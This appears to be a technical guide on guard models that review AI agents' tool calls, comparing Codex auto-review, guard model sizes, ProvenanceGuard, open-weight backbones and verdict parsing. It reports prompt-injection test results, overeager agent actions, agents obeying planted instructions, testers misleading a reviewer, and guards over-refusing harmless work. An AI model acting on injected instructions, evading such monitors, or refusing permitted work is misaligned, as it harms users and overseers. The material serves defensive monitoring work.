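Codex replaces the quick check with a sandbox, which uses no tokens. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 7.2% needed a review, close to the 8.5% that Claude Code's quick check flagged.

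The reviewer is a second Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with reasoning set to low (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it receives tool results and the messages the agent shows the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, but OpenAI says it rarely does. The reviewer can therefore trace where a file name or job number came from, but it reads more text per check, and an attacker can try to influence it through the tool results.

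| OpenAI's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests approved by users in real internal work | Reviewer approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Reviewer refused 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | Reviewer refused 99.3% |
| All categories of prompt injection, including deletion and tampering | Reviewer refused 90.2% |

If every user approval was correct, the reviewer's false-positive rate is 0.9% of requests, or about one mistaken refusal per 1,500 actions. Some of those refusals may have been right, since people often approve prompts without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of all refusals. In the snapshot, the reviewer refused seven requests, and three of those ended with a question to the user. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals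 in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn.

The recall figures apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. If a fifth of an agent's dangerous actions took place inside the sandbox, a reviewer that refused 90% of the rest would catch only 72% of the total. An agent can damage any file the sandbox lets it write to, so a tighter sandbox may improve safety more than a better reviewer. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

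Reviews are free for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account and don't count toward usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Codex rate card*. Customers who use an API key pay normal API prices for the tokens Codex uses, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* in May 2026, so they should budget for reviews unless their bill shows otherwise.

The number of reviews can be surprisingly high. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that Auto-review accounted for far more of their company's 12,092 turns in one month than the models the company had chosen. This is one customer's account, and turns don't translate directly into tokens. If ordinary work triggers many reviews, OpenAI recommends adding the folders and exact commands the agent needs to the sandbox's permissions.

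OpenAI can also change the reviewer's model. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI replaced the fixed name gpt-5.4 in the software with the label codex-auto-review. Such a label lets a provider switch to a cheaper or better model without changing the name customers see in their logs. Operators who rely on a provider's built-in guard should therefore repeat a small set of tests regularly, even if their own settings haven't changed.

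## Choosing the size of the guard's model

Operators who choose the guard's model have to decide on its size, which is usually measured in parameters, the values that a model learns in training. A larger model needs more memory and more computing per token, so it costs more to run.

Published scores don't readily show whether a larger model makes a guard more reliable, because large and small guards often differ in other ways too. The developers may have trained the larger one on more data, or on data closer to the test. One guard may write out its reasoning before the verdict, and another may split the judgement into several calls. An operator who credits size for the whole difference may pay for a larger model when better training or a better procedure would have improved reliability more.

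### Two results on size

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 content-moderation models on 5,000 exchanges that began with English or Chinese prompts. Each exchange has a prompt, the reasoning that a model wrote before answering, and its final response. The guards labelled each part as safe or unsafe, and three large language models supplied most of the correct labels by majority vote. Five families came in more than one size (0.6B means 0.6 billion parameters), with these F1 scores in percent:

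| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.37 | 52.85 | 51.01 |
| | 8B | 73.14 | 63.08 | 65.95 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 49.35 | 53.92 | 50.38 |
| | 9B | 60.47 | 59.02 | 57.88 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.47 | 71.79 | 81.52 |
| | 4B | 88.31 | 72.04 | 83.05 |
| | 8B | 88.43 | 75.73 | 83.64 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.53 | 65.91 | 68.68 |
| | 8B | 91.17 | 82.57 | 84.15 |
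| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.24 | 76.55 | 81.65 |
| | 8B | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 |

The largest model in each family did best on all three parts, but the gain over the smallest ranged from 0.03 points to almost 25. Differences between families were just as large. The 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard beat the 12B Llama Guard 4 by at least 18 points on every part.

More training data may explain some of this. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B on the same base model, but trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.80 million. YuFeng-XGuard scored 8.5 points higher on reasoning and 2.5 points higher on responses, but no higher on prompts. Wu and colleagues call this suggestive rather than causal, because data quality and training details may also differ. YuFeng-XGuard also explains its verdicts and Qwen3Guard doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

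In *UNIGUARD* (2026), Pham, Vu and colleagues found almost no effect of size. They took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other formats, including conversations and the trajectories of single agents and groups of agents. They then trained Qwen3Guard models of three sizes to judge a case consistently across formats. Of their three tests, ATBench contains complete agent runs, PolicyGuardBench asks whether a run breaks a written policy, and DynaBench does the same for interactions under policies that change from one example to the next. The scores are again F1 in percent:

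| Guard | ATBench | DynaBench | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before the new training | 9.83 | 56.67 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, before the new training | 8.28 | 70.41 | 8.02 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.40 | 74.93 | 64.78 |
| UniGuard 4B | 67.05 | 74.74 | 65.80 |
| UniGuard 8B | 66.82 | 75.00 | 65.80 |
| UniGuard 0.6B, without single-agent trajectories in training | 62.35 | 73.80 | 60.45 |
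| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.89 | 75.32 | 62.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.52 | 76.90 | 81.79 |

Increasing the guard model's size from 0.6B to 8B parameters added at most one point, while the new training added between 18 and 61 points to the smallest model. That model roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all three tests but scored 17 points lower than GPT-5.2 on PolicyGuardBench.

### Do the different tasks explain the disagreement?

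The benefit of a larger model varies between tasks, but it isn't consistently smaller for agents. TRACE tests text moderation, whereas two of UniGuard's three tests use agent runs, and both papers include Qwen3Guard at 0.6B and 4B. On TRACE, the 4B model scored higher than the 0.6B model by 2.8 points on prompts, 0.3 on reasoning and 1.5 on responses. On UniGuard's tests, before the new training, it scored 1.6 points lower on ATBench but 3.8 higher on PolicyGuardBench and 13.7 higher on DynaBench.

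On DynaBench, the most informative case, the 13.7-point gap between the two sizes disappeared once both models had received the new training. The task stayed the same, so the training must have closed the gap.

The newer families in TRACE fit this explanation. Their developers trained them mainly on prompts and responses, so reasoning is a less familiar format. On prompts, the 8B versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard beat the 0.6B versions by 3.0 and 0.03 points. On reasoning, the gaps were 3.9 and 7.7 points, and PolyGuard gained almost 17 points from a larger model. A larger model seems to handle unfamiliar text better, so size matters less once the training covers that kind of text. However, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma gained most from size on prompts, so this can't be the whole explanation.

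A larger model also can't always make up for a lack of training. The 4B Qwen3Guard was almost useless on ATBench before it was trained on agent trajectories. TRACE includes encoded prompts, which hide a harmful request in a cipher or in Base64. On the reasoning that followed them, Qwen3Guard scored zero at 0.6B and 4B, and 3.7% at 8B.

Model size may still matter for agent guards, even though UniGuard's three sizes scored about the same. All three learned from the same 1,000 cases, which may be too few for a larger model to show an advantage. Higher scores were possible, since a 4B model trained specifically on policy violations reached 87.59% on PolicyGuardBench. The three models may also make different kinds of errors despite their similar F1 scores. If half of ATBench's runs are unsafe, a guard that flags every run would get an F1 of 66.7%, about the same as all three UniGuard models.

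StepGuard, a 4B guard trained on agents' steps, rivals larger models. An operator is therefore better off looking first for a model trained on records like those the guard will read, rather than for a larger one.

### Splitting the judgement into smaller checks

The procedure a guard follows can also make up for a smaller model. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which tries to trace each proposed tool call back to the user's request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. It looks for misunderstandings, not attacks. For example, a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent proposes to send him money instead.

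A fixed rule lets tools through if they only read information. For the other tools, the guard's model works through three stages:

1. The tool check decides whether the tool suits the subtask that the agent is working on.
2. The parameter check identifies the values that should come from the context, such as an amount or a recipient, and then looks for evidence for each one. It skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
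3. The interpretation check decides whether the context justifies more than one next action. The model doesn't receive the proposed action at this stage, so it can't simply find reasons to support it.

The guard blocks the action at the first failure. It made 3.6 model calls per test case on average.

She and colleagues compared this with a single prompt that asks directly whether the action is misaligned. They used 148 misaligned runs from Agent-SafetyBench, mostly with incomplete requests, and 62 misaligned and 326 successful runs from WorkBench, a simulated workplace. The runs averaged about two steps, and each model judged every run five times. Each pair in the table gives the percentage for the direct prompt, then for ProvenanceGuard.

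| Backbone | Missed, Agent-SafetyBench | Missed, WorkBench | Successful WorkBench runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.3 → 2.6 | 2.3 → 7.4 | 45.2 → 13.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.0 → 1.2 | 13.9 → 2.9 | 37.3 → 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.9 → 1.4 | 64.8 → 15.5 | 15.3 → 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.8 → 1.4 | 47.7 → 29.0 | 26.7 → 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 → 1.1 | 3.5 → 0.3 | 41.4 → 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.4 → 1.4 | 49.0 → 16.8 | 19.8 → 12.5 |
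| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 → 1.8 | 32.9 → 15.2 | 24.2 → 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.9 → 4.6 | 66.8 → 51.0 | 16.9 → 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.5 → 1.2 | 13.1 → 19.5 | 39.8 → 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.6 → 2.0 | 26.5 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 18.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight) | 57.8 → 4.2 | 35.5 → 33.3 | 38.3 → 14.7 |

On incomplete requests, the added structure almost removed the differences between models. The 9B Qwen model missed 4.2% and GPT-5 missed 2.6%. The interpretation check probably accounts for much of this, because it replaces a broad judgement with a narrower search for alternatives.

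On WorkBench, where agents also chose wrong tools or values, miss rates still ranged from 0.3% to 51.0%. The structure didn't help Qwen find many more of these errors, but it cut interruptions by more than half. GPT-5 mini with ProvenanceGuard missed about as few errors as GPT-5 with the direct prompt, and interrupted 14.2% of successful runs instead of 45.2%. Some of those interruptions may be justified, since a request can be unclear even if the agent guessed correctly.

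Putting ProvenanceGuard's criteria into a single prompt reduced misses, but not as much as the full guard, which uses separate calls. Averaged over the 11 models, misses on Agent-SafetyBench fell from 44.3% with the direct prompt to 14.7% with this longer prompt and 2.1% with the full guard. On WorkBench, they fell from 32.4% to 20.9% and 18.7%. The longer prompt also interrupted 36.8% of successful runs, compared with 13.0% for the full guard, so the main benefit of separate calls is fewer interruptions.

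ProvenanceGuard interrupted 14.5% of the 34 Agent-SafetyBench runs that human annotators judged fully aligned, compared with 10.9% for the direct prompt. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The tool check has a more basic weakness because it relies on the agent's own account of its subtask, which GPT-5 reconstructed for these tests. If the agent has misunderstood the request, a wrong action can pass because it fits the agent's plan. For a related reason, Anthropic doesn't show Claude Code's classifier the agent's explanations.

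### What the additional calls cost

She and her colleagues measured costs on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at July 2026 prices. The last two columns show what their average token counts would cost at the prices used earlier for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, without caching. All costs are in cents per case.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Measured average cost | On Terra | On Luna |
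|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 1,303 | 377 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Single prompt with the criteria | 1,657 | 1,212 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| ProvenanceGuard | 3,979 | 1,761 | 1.1 | 1.28 | 0.13 |

The full guard costs about four times as much as the direct prompt on the same model, so running it on a model at less than a quarter of the price makes it cheaper than the direct prompt on the more expensive model. On Luna, it would cost less than half as much as the direct prompt on Terra. In the measured costs, ProvenanceGuard on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also cheaper than the direct prompt on GPT-5.

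These were short runs. In the earlier example with 40 actions, four calls per action would cost about 50 cents with caching, compared with 15 cents for one call per action. If only a quarter of the actions changed anything and the guard skipped the rest, the cost of using four calls would fall to about 15 cents. These estimates assume that the four calls begin with the same text and can share a cache.

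A small model on the operator's own machine is not necessarily faster than a hosted one, because response time depends on the hardware as well as the model. ProvenanceGuard took 7.5 seconds per case with Qwen 3.5 9B, which ran on one Nvidia 5090 with reasoning switched off and the server limited to a single thread. It took 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, including network delay.

An operator could shorten the procedure. The list of values that need evidence depends only on the tool's documentation, so the model could produce it once per tool instead of once per action. The interpretation check could also run at the same time as the tool check, though the operator would then pay for both even when the tool check fails.

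### What reasoning adds

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., January 2025) tested whether small content-moderation models benefit from reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o write the reasoning for about 127,000 labelled examples, then trained Llama models of three sizes to produce both the reasoning and the verdict. They trained the models further on examples the models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The table gives each model's average F1 over six tests of detecting harmful prompts.

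| Model | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.68 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 80.76 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, no reasoning | 68.47 |
| GPT-4o, without and with step-by-step reasoning | 70.00 and 78.00 |
| GPT-4, without and with step-by-step reasoning | 76.61 and 76.92 |

The 1B model with reasoning beat an 8B model without it by nine points, but the two also had different training data. Reasoning added eight points to GPT-4o, which is a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. It added only 0.3 points to GPT-4, so the benefit isn't guaranteed. Increasing the model size from 3B to 8B also added only 0.3 points.

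In the training examples, this reasoning averages 3.6 steps with a length of 134 each. That is roughly 120 tokens if the length is in characters, or 480 if it is in tokens. At $5 per million output tokens, the reasoning would cost about 0.06 to 0.24 cents per check. At the earlier speed of 100 tokens per second, it would take about 1.2 to 4.8 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for a five-token verdict.

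All three sizes learned from the same reasoning, so they probably generate about the same number of tokens. A smaller model saves time and money on each token. On a lightly loaded GPU, generation speed is roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters, so a 1B model can generate 120 tokens in about the time an 8B model needs for 15. A small model can therefore generate a short chain of reasoning as quickly as a larger one generates a brief verdict.

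Pham and colleagues avoid this cost by adding a small classification layer to the model. It returns a probability without writing any text.

### Stronger models can refuse more

A guard with a more capable model may catch more harmful content but also refuse more legitimate requests. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, a guard for agents that search the web and write reports. It checks the request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. The researchers tested it with different guard models on 828 queries, keeping the agent on o4-mini throughout.

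| Guard's model | Defence success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.53% | 5.90% |
| o4-mini | 53.73% | 6.51% |
| GPT-4o | 53.61% | 3.73% |

The guard's defense rate on harmful cases was 8.9 percentage points higher with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. Its over-refusal rate was also 2.2 points higher, but in a test of this size that difference could be chance. With o4-mini, the guard had the highest over-refusal rate and was no safer than with GPT-4o, so over-refusal doesn't simply rise with a model's ability.

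Models also differ in how readily they flag something as dangerous. With the direct prompt on WorkBench, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of misaligned runs and interrupted 45.2% of successful ones, while GPT-4.1 missed 64.8% and interrupted 15.3%. GPT-5 missed fewer partly because it flagged more runs of both kinds. A fair comparison of model sizes therefore requires miss rates measured at the same false-positive rate.

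### Finding the smallest model that is good enough

The operator should first decide how often users will accept a wrongful block. Suppose they will accept one in every ten runs. If the guard's model checks 40 actions per run and errors are independent, the model's false-positive rate can be at most 0.26%. If a sandbox or an allow list leaves only three actions for the model to check, the limit rises to about 3.5%. Reducing the number of checks can therefore make a smaller model acceptable.

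The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the highest acceptable miss rate for each kind of dangerous action, based on the damage that a miss could cause.
2. Collect harmless and dangerous actions from the agent's own work, and keep some of them aside for the final measurement.
3. Give every candidate the same policy, the same context, the same reasoning allowance and the same procedure.
4. Adjust each model's threshold until it reaches the false-positive limit. If a model gives only a yes or no, adjust its prompt instead.
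5. Measure both error rates on the actions kept aside, starting with the smallest model, and take the first one that meets both limits.

Proprietary models' sizes are often secret, so the cost per check can be used instead. To show with 95% confidence that a guard's false-positive rate is below 0.26%, the guard must check about 1,150 harmless actions without wrongly blocking any. For a limit of 3.5%, about 85 are enough.

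The WorkBench results can serve as an example, with interruptions of successful runs standing in for false positives. If the operator allows up to 15% interruptions and 5% misses, no model qualifies with the direct prompt. With ProvenanceGuard, GPT-5 mini qualifies, but GPT-5 doesn't because it misses 7.4%. The two models differ by only about three of the 62 misaligned runs, so confirming the difference would require a larger test. If the operator accepts up to 20% misses, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also qualifies, but the 9B Qwen model still doesn't.

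If no affordable model passes, the operator can try clearer criteria, separate checks or training on agent trajectories before paying for a larger model. The operator can also let a small model decide only the cases it is confident about. Pham and colleagues tested this with the 0.6B UniGuard. On ATBench, it decided 73% of the cases, and its F1 on those was 74.95%, compared with 66.40% on all cases. If a larger model that costs ten times as much per check handled the other 27%, the average check would cost 37% as much as using the larger model for every case.

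This works only if the small model's confidence is reliable on the agent's own records. Without the part of the training that corrects overconfidence and underconfidence, the same model decided only 34% of the cases at its chosen threshold. The larger model would then have to handle the other 66%, and the average cost would rise to 76% of the cost of using the larger model alone.

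## Putting a general-purpose open model behind the same guard

The simplest way to replace a proprietary guard model is to keep the guard's prompt and code but send its requests to an open-weight chat model. This needs no training, and the operator can undo it by changing one setting. The loss in accuracy depends on the model and on how much of the judgement is handled in the guard's code.

### The guard's model or the agent's model

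A paper that reports a guard works with several models may have changed either the guard's own model (its backbone) or the agent's model. Results from changing the backbone are the useful ones for an operator who wants a cheaper guard, because they show whether an open model can judge actions. Changing the agent's model only shows whether the guard can protect a different agent.

*GuardianAgentBench* runs agents on six models, including the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2, but its guard always runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator who copied this setup with an open model for the agent would still pay Anthropic for every guard check.

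*AgentCanary* (2026) tested three runtime defences on agents running on five open-weight models. The best combination, GLM-5 with a defence called ClawKeeper, scored 64.1 overall, while an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9 without any defence. Choosing a cheaper model for the agent can therefore reduce security by more than a guard restores.

### GuardAgent on GPT-4 and three Llama models

An early example of such a swap is GuardAgent, the guard from June 2024 whose model writes a program for each check. Its prompt includes worked examples and a list of ready-made functions for looking up permissions and rules. Xiang and colleagues ran the guard on four models in two tests:

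- In the medical test, an agent answers questions from intensive-care records. Physicians, nurses and administrators may each use only certain databases and columns. Of the 316 requests, 162 break these limits.
- In the web test, an agent carries out 200 tasks for users with different profiles. Half of the tasks break one of six rules, such as that a user without a driver's license can't rent a car.

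The baseline is a plain prompt that gives the same model the rules and examples and asks for a verdict without any code. Each pair in the table shows the percentage for the plain prompt, then for GuardAgent.

| Guard's model | Medical: correct verdicts | Medical: violations missed | Medical: violations fully explained | Web: correct verdicts | Web: violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 67.9 → 97.5 | 82.5 → 90.0 | 35.0 → 20.0 |
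| Llama 3 70B | 92.1 → 98.4 | 11.1 → 3.1 | 41.4 → 96.9 | 76.5 → 83.5 | 43.0 → 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 → 98.4 | 11.7 → 3.1 | 45.7 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 84.5 | 30.0 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 → 99.1 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 91.4 → 96.9 | 80.5 → 93.0 | 37.0 → 6.0 |

In the medical test, replacing GPT-4 with one of the two older Llama models lowered GuardAgent's accuracy by 0.3 points, because it missed one more of the 162 violations. With Llama 3.3, it missed one fewer than with GPT-4. The share of violations that the guard explained in full fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

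The differences are larger on the web test. Compared with GPT-4, accuracy was 6.5 points lower with Llama 3 and 5.5 points lower with Llama 3.1, but 3 points higher with Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 caught 14 more violations than GPT-4, but its precision of 92.2% implies that it also blocked about 8 of the 100 harmless tasks. Llama 3.1 blocked about 14, and GPT-4 blocked none. Xiang and colleagues report that the guard never stopped the agent from completing a harmless task, but that can't be right for Llama 3.3 or Llama 3.1 if the precision figures are correct.

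With the plain prompt, switching from GPT-4 to one of the older Llama models lowered the medical test score by about five points. GuardAgent's code removed almost all of that loss because it compares the request with the permissions exactly. In one case, a nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses may not use. The plainly prompted model added that database to the nurse's permissions and allowed the request.

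The ready-made functions and worked examples matter too. Without them, the share of GPT-4's programs for the medical test that ran at the first attempt fell from 100% to 90.8%, and accuracy also fell to 90.8%. Xiang and colleagues didn't repeat this on the Llama models. All four models are now old, and both tests use a few explicit rules that a program can look up. A program can't as easily look up whether a user meant to authorize a deletion, so a guard that has to decide this depends more on its model.

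### Applying a written policy

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested newer models on policies that leave more to interpretation. The model reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, together with a policy, and has to list every rule that the conversation violates. Each of the 1,000 conversations comes with three policies:

- a basic policy with about 16 rules that the model can check independently
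- a policy with about 29 rules, some of which waive or tighten others in certain circumstances
- a policy with about 33 rules that use invented concepts, which the model has to learn from the prompt

The main score averages four levels of strictness. For a conversation that violates six rules, two levels require the exact list of those rules, and the other two allow one missing rule and one wrongly added rule. The table shows results, in percent, for seven of the ten general-purpose models.

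| Model | Main score | Exact list, basic policy | Exact list, rules with exceptions | Exact list, invented concepts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.9 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 | 5.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open-weight) | 52.3 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 52.2 | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6 | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 | 0.4 |
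| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 42.7 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.6 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

GPT-5.5 leads the two best open models by only about two points, and Zhang and colleagues found that both open models cost much less to run than the most expensive models. The lead also depends on leaving refusals out of the score. A guard that refuses to judge a conversation gives no verdict, so an operator should count refusals as failures. If refusals are spread evenly over the test, counting them this way lowers GPT-5.5's score to about 49.9%, while Kimi-K2.6 gets 50.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49.0%.

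All the scores are low, and no model found the exact list of violated rules in more than 14% of cases with invented concepts. A guard that only has to allow or block would do better, since one correctly identified violation is enough to block. But the test provides little evidence about wrongful blocks, because an average case violates five to seven rules.

On the basic policy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main score was 70.8% and GPT-5.5's was 70.7%. An operator with a short list of independent rules may therefore lose nothing by switching from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models' scores differ more on complicated policies. With invented concepts, GPT-5.5 scored 32.9%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.6%, GLM-5.1 17.0% and the proprietary Grok 4.3 only 11.9%.

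All models used their strongest reasoning setting. Raising GPT-5.5's setting from low to the highest added 14.5 points with invented concepts but made little difference on the basic policy. An operator with simple rules can therefore probably use a lower setting and save most of the output cost.

Some open models need the policy in smaller pieces. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which takes a written policy in its prompt, scored 23.6% when it had to apply the whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.3 points from this change. But judging one rule at a time averages about 26 calls per conversation, which can cancel out the savings from a cheaper model. An operator would also have to identify the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, which the benchmark supplied.

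The comparison may slightly favor the proprietary models. Four proprietary models wrote the test's conversations and policies and chose the correct answers by majority vote, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are successors to two of them. However, human experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they reviewed. The test also uses chatbot conversations, so it doesn't show whether the models can judge a shell command.

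### AgentBouncer on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

AgentBouncer's model judges what a coding agent is about to do on a real machine. Joos and Pradel repeated their test after replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both the agent and the guard.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna for both | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for both |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 10.59% | 7.65% |
| Tasks solved without an attack | 72.94% | 87.06% |
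| Harmless tool calls with a wrongful refusal | 3.42% | 0.35% |
| Harmless tool calls that failed because of the guard | 0.25% | 0.40% |

The open model did better on three of the four measures, so a coding agent and its guard can both run on open weights without an obvious loss. Both the agent and the guard changed, so the test doesn't show which change helped. The higher share of solved tasks probably comes from a better agent, since the guard had hardly affected that share with Luna. Of 340 attacks, 26 succeeded with DeepSeek and 36 with Luna, a difference that could be due to chance or to the agent. The Luna agent carried out the planted instruction or ran the malicious code in 98.53% of cases. If the DeepSeek agent did so less often, fewer attacks would succeed even with a weaker guard. Running the DeepSeek agent without a guard, or with Luna as its guard, would help settle this.

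The drop in wrongful refusals is also hard to interpret. In the attack runs with Luna, 79% of wrongful refusals concerned /etc/passwd, the system file of user names. Under AgentBouncer's prompt, the model must deny access to this file unless the task requires it. DeepSeek may have applied that instruction less strictly, or the agent in its runs may have used fewer commands that read the file.

This guard's model is also easy to replace, because it makes few decisions and gets a short prompt with explicit guidelines. The same swap might hurt performance more in a guard that gives its model the whole trajectory.

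### Changing only the agent's model

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) kept the guard fixed and ran agents on five different models. The guard uses code, not a language model, to decide whether an action may run. The code translates each tool call into a general type of action and checks that the facts required for that action are true. Sending an email, for example, requires a verified recipient. If an attacker's message claims that an address is already verified, the guard still blocks the email until the agent has looked the address up in the contacts. GPT-4o helped write the rules, and the researchers froze them before the test.

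On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the five agents. The agents completed between 23.4% and 61.4% of tasks when there was no attack, and between 28.0% and 69.8% under attack. Because the rules stay the same when the model changes, a weaker agent completes fewer tasks but gets no extra permissions.

The rules also limit what a better agent can achieve. This table compares two of the agents on the tasks without attacks:

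| Agent's model | Tasks completed without a guard | Tasks completed with SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 87.3% | 61.4% |

Switching from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.8-Flash raises the score by almost 20 points without the guard but by less than 3 with it. On AgentDyn's longer tasks, the guard cut Qwen3.8-Flash's score from 73.3% to 26.7%. An operator who relies on strict rules may therefore pay for a better agent and get little of the benefit.

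The rules were only part of the reason the attacks failed. In 421 of the 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD altered at least one tool result before the agent's model read it. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs. The rules rejected or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and one was carried out in 26, though none of these achieved the attacker's goal. (The groups overlap because an agent can make several proposals.) Xiong and colleagues warn that seeing no successful attacks doesn't guarantee that none can succeed. With 477 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

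SecureGARD suggests that an operator who wants to replace the guard's model should first move as many decisions as possible into code. GuardAgent's medical test is consistent with this, since the choice of model mattered least where a program made the comparison. Neither result shows that an open model can take over the remaining decisions.

### Open models that failed as judges

The clearest negative result comes from *aipsy-judge* (2026), which rates the psychological safety of chatbots. It gave seven open-weight models the same prompt, parser (the code that reads the verdict) and number of retries as the proprietary judges. Six of the seven failed:

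| Model | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Only 22% of items got a readable verdict |
| Mistral Nemo | Only 47% of items got a readable verdict |
| Gemma 2 9B | Only 56% of items got a readable verdict |
| Qwen3 14B | Readable verdicts, but caught 2% of safety failures |
| Qwen3 8B | Readable verdicts, but caught none |
| Phi-4 | Readable verdicts, but caught none |

An operator will notice unreadable verdicts at once. A model that approves nearly everything is more dangerous, because its output looks correct and it rarely interrupts anyone. These models are small, mostly from 2024, and they rated conversations on a scale instead of allowing or blocking actions. Still, an agent guard could fail the same way, and only a test with known dangerous actions would reveal it.

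Open models also differ a great deal from each other. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested two of them with a plain judging prompt on 1,785 texts. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged 64.1% correctly, while gpt-oss-20b, less than a third of its size, reached 86.8%. The Llama model missed 560 of the 799 harmful texts. It failed to give a valid verdict on 225 texts, but even if all of those were among the misses, it misjudged the other 335, so fixing its output format would not have made it a good judge.

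Such differences can remain after training. *Trust No Tool* (2026) used the same training procedure and input format to train six base models as guards against misleading tool results. The resulting guards scored from 39.0 to 84.2 on the paper's combined measure of safety and usefulness. On tools from other test collections, the best scored only 56.9. An operator should therefore test several open models before concluding whether open models in general are good enough.

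### Verdicts the software can't read

A guard's code usually needs the verdict in a fixed format, often JSON, which puts each value under a named label. AgentBouncer's prompt, for instance, specifies a single JSON object with a reason and a decision, and no text around it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that only a few models consistently return pure JSON, although most can include a valid object somewhere in their answer. Proprietary models also fail at this, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets.

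*EHR-Bench* (2026) has figures from a recruitment task with 872 answers per model. The last column applies the share of unreadable answers to the earlier example with 40 checks, assuming errors are independent.

| Model | Readable JSON | Chance of at least one unreadable verdict in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | None observed |
| Kimi-K3 (open-weight) | 99.77% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.39% | 48% |
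| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.17% | 52% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 34.17% | Practically certain |

About two thirds of the actions checked by MiniMax-M3 would get no readable verdict, so the guard would have to either block them or let them run without a valid check. However, a more tolerant parser found exactly one verdict in each of the model's 872 answers, and 70.07% of those verdicts were correct.

Tolerant parsing can work well. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a parser that removes formatting marks, takes the first JSON object in the answer and, if that fails, looks for one of the allowed labels. The parser could read the verdict in all 72,620 answers.

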